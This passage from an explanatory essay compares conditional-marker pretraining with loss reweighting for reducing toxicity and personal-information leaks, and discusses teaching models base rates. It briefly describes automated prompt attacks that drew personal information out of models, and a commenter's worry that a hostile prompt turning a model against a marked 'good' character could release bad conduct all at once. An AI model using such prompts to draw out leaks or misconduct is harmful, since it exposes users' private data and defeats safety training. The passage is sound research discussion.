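The model thus learns what bad text looks like and that such text doesn't follow the "good" marker. Korbak and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and several alternatives on three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following a style guide for Python code. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

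Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and it was the only method with one of the best trade-offs between good conduct and general ability on all three tasks. Filtering out low-scoring documents also worked well on conduct, but on two of the tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

One of the alternatives closely resembles an importance weight. It multiplies the loss on each piece of text by

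exp(*R*/*β*),

where *R* is the piece's score and *β* sets how strongly scores matter. If a surely toxic sentence scores −1, a harmless one scores 0 and *β* is 0.5, the toxic sentence gets a weight of 0.14 and the harmless one a weight of 1. This improved conduct only slightly and noticeably reduced general ability. The weights came from preferences, not from real-world frequencies, but the comparison suggests that telling a model which text is bad can work better than making the bad text count for less.

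Labelling from the start also worked better than adding labels late. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels in only the second half, and 0.0023 with labels in only the last tenth. When another model searched for prompts that would make the models leak such information, the fully labelled model took ten rounds to reach the score that a late-labelled model reached after one. No method stopped the attacks, and scores were still rising after ten rounds.

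Korbak and colleagues report that Google's PaLM 2 project (2023) later got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of its pretraining data. A later comparison by Li and colleagues was less favourable. These tests covered faults that a scorer can find in a sentence or a line. Deception may be visible only across a whole conversation, and it is unknown whether such markers would work for it in a large model.

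Labels could also carry information about frequency. A developer might label text as crime fiction, local news or a transcript of recorded conversation, and the model could learn a separate rate of harm for each without any reweighting. But labels cannot supply a rate that none of the text has, so a label meaning "as often as in real life" would need some text in which behaviour occurs at that rate.

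A commenter on Turner's essay raises another risk. If a special marker ties all good conduct to one character, a hostile prompt that turns the model against that character might bring out all the bad conduct at once. The commenter cites emergent misalignment as a sign that models can flip like this, but it is unclear whether markers would make such a flip more likely.

### Stating the rate or looking it up

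A model could also learn a base rate from a sentence that states it, such as "The United States had 4.1 murders per 100,000 inhabitants in 2025". A reweighted corpus would need thousands of stories to imply the same rate. A developer could add such sentences and tables for every behaviour with a reliable statistic, and include the place, year and unit, which weights can't express. Plečko and colleagues found better scores on subjects with published tables, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that this works.

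Looking a rate up when it is needed has the further advantage of staying current. The one available test is discouraging, because web access did not improve any of GPT-4.1's 11 zero scores. But those were the model's worst tasks, and each asked about combinations of characteristics, for which there may be no published table. The scoring could also have hidden an improvement. A task's score is

100 × max(1 − *D*/*D*₀, 0),

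where *D* is the model's error and *D*₀ the error of an ignorant guess. A model that cut its error from three times *D*₀ to just above *D*₀ would score zero both times. A fairer test would include rates that agencies publish, and would let the model analyse the survey data itself when they don't.

Stated or retrieved rates mainly help when a question calls for a number. A model writing a story about a lost wallet has no obvious reason to consult a statistic, and an assistant deciding whether to trust a user may not consult one either. The colour tests suggest that a model can have learned a fact without using it, so a correct figure in the training data may not affect the model's other judgements. To change those judgements, a developer would have to train the model to use the figure or change the text that shaped them.
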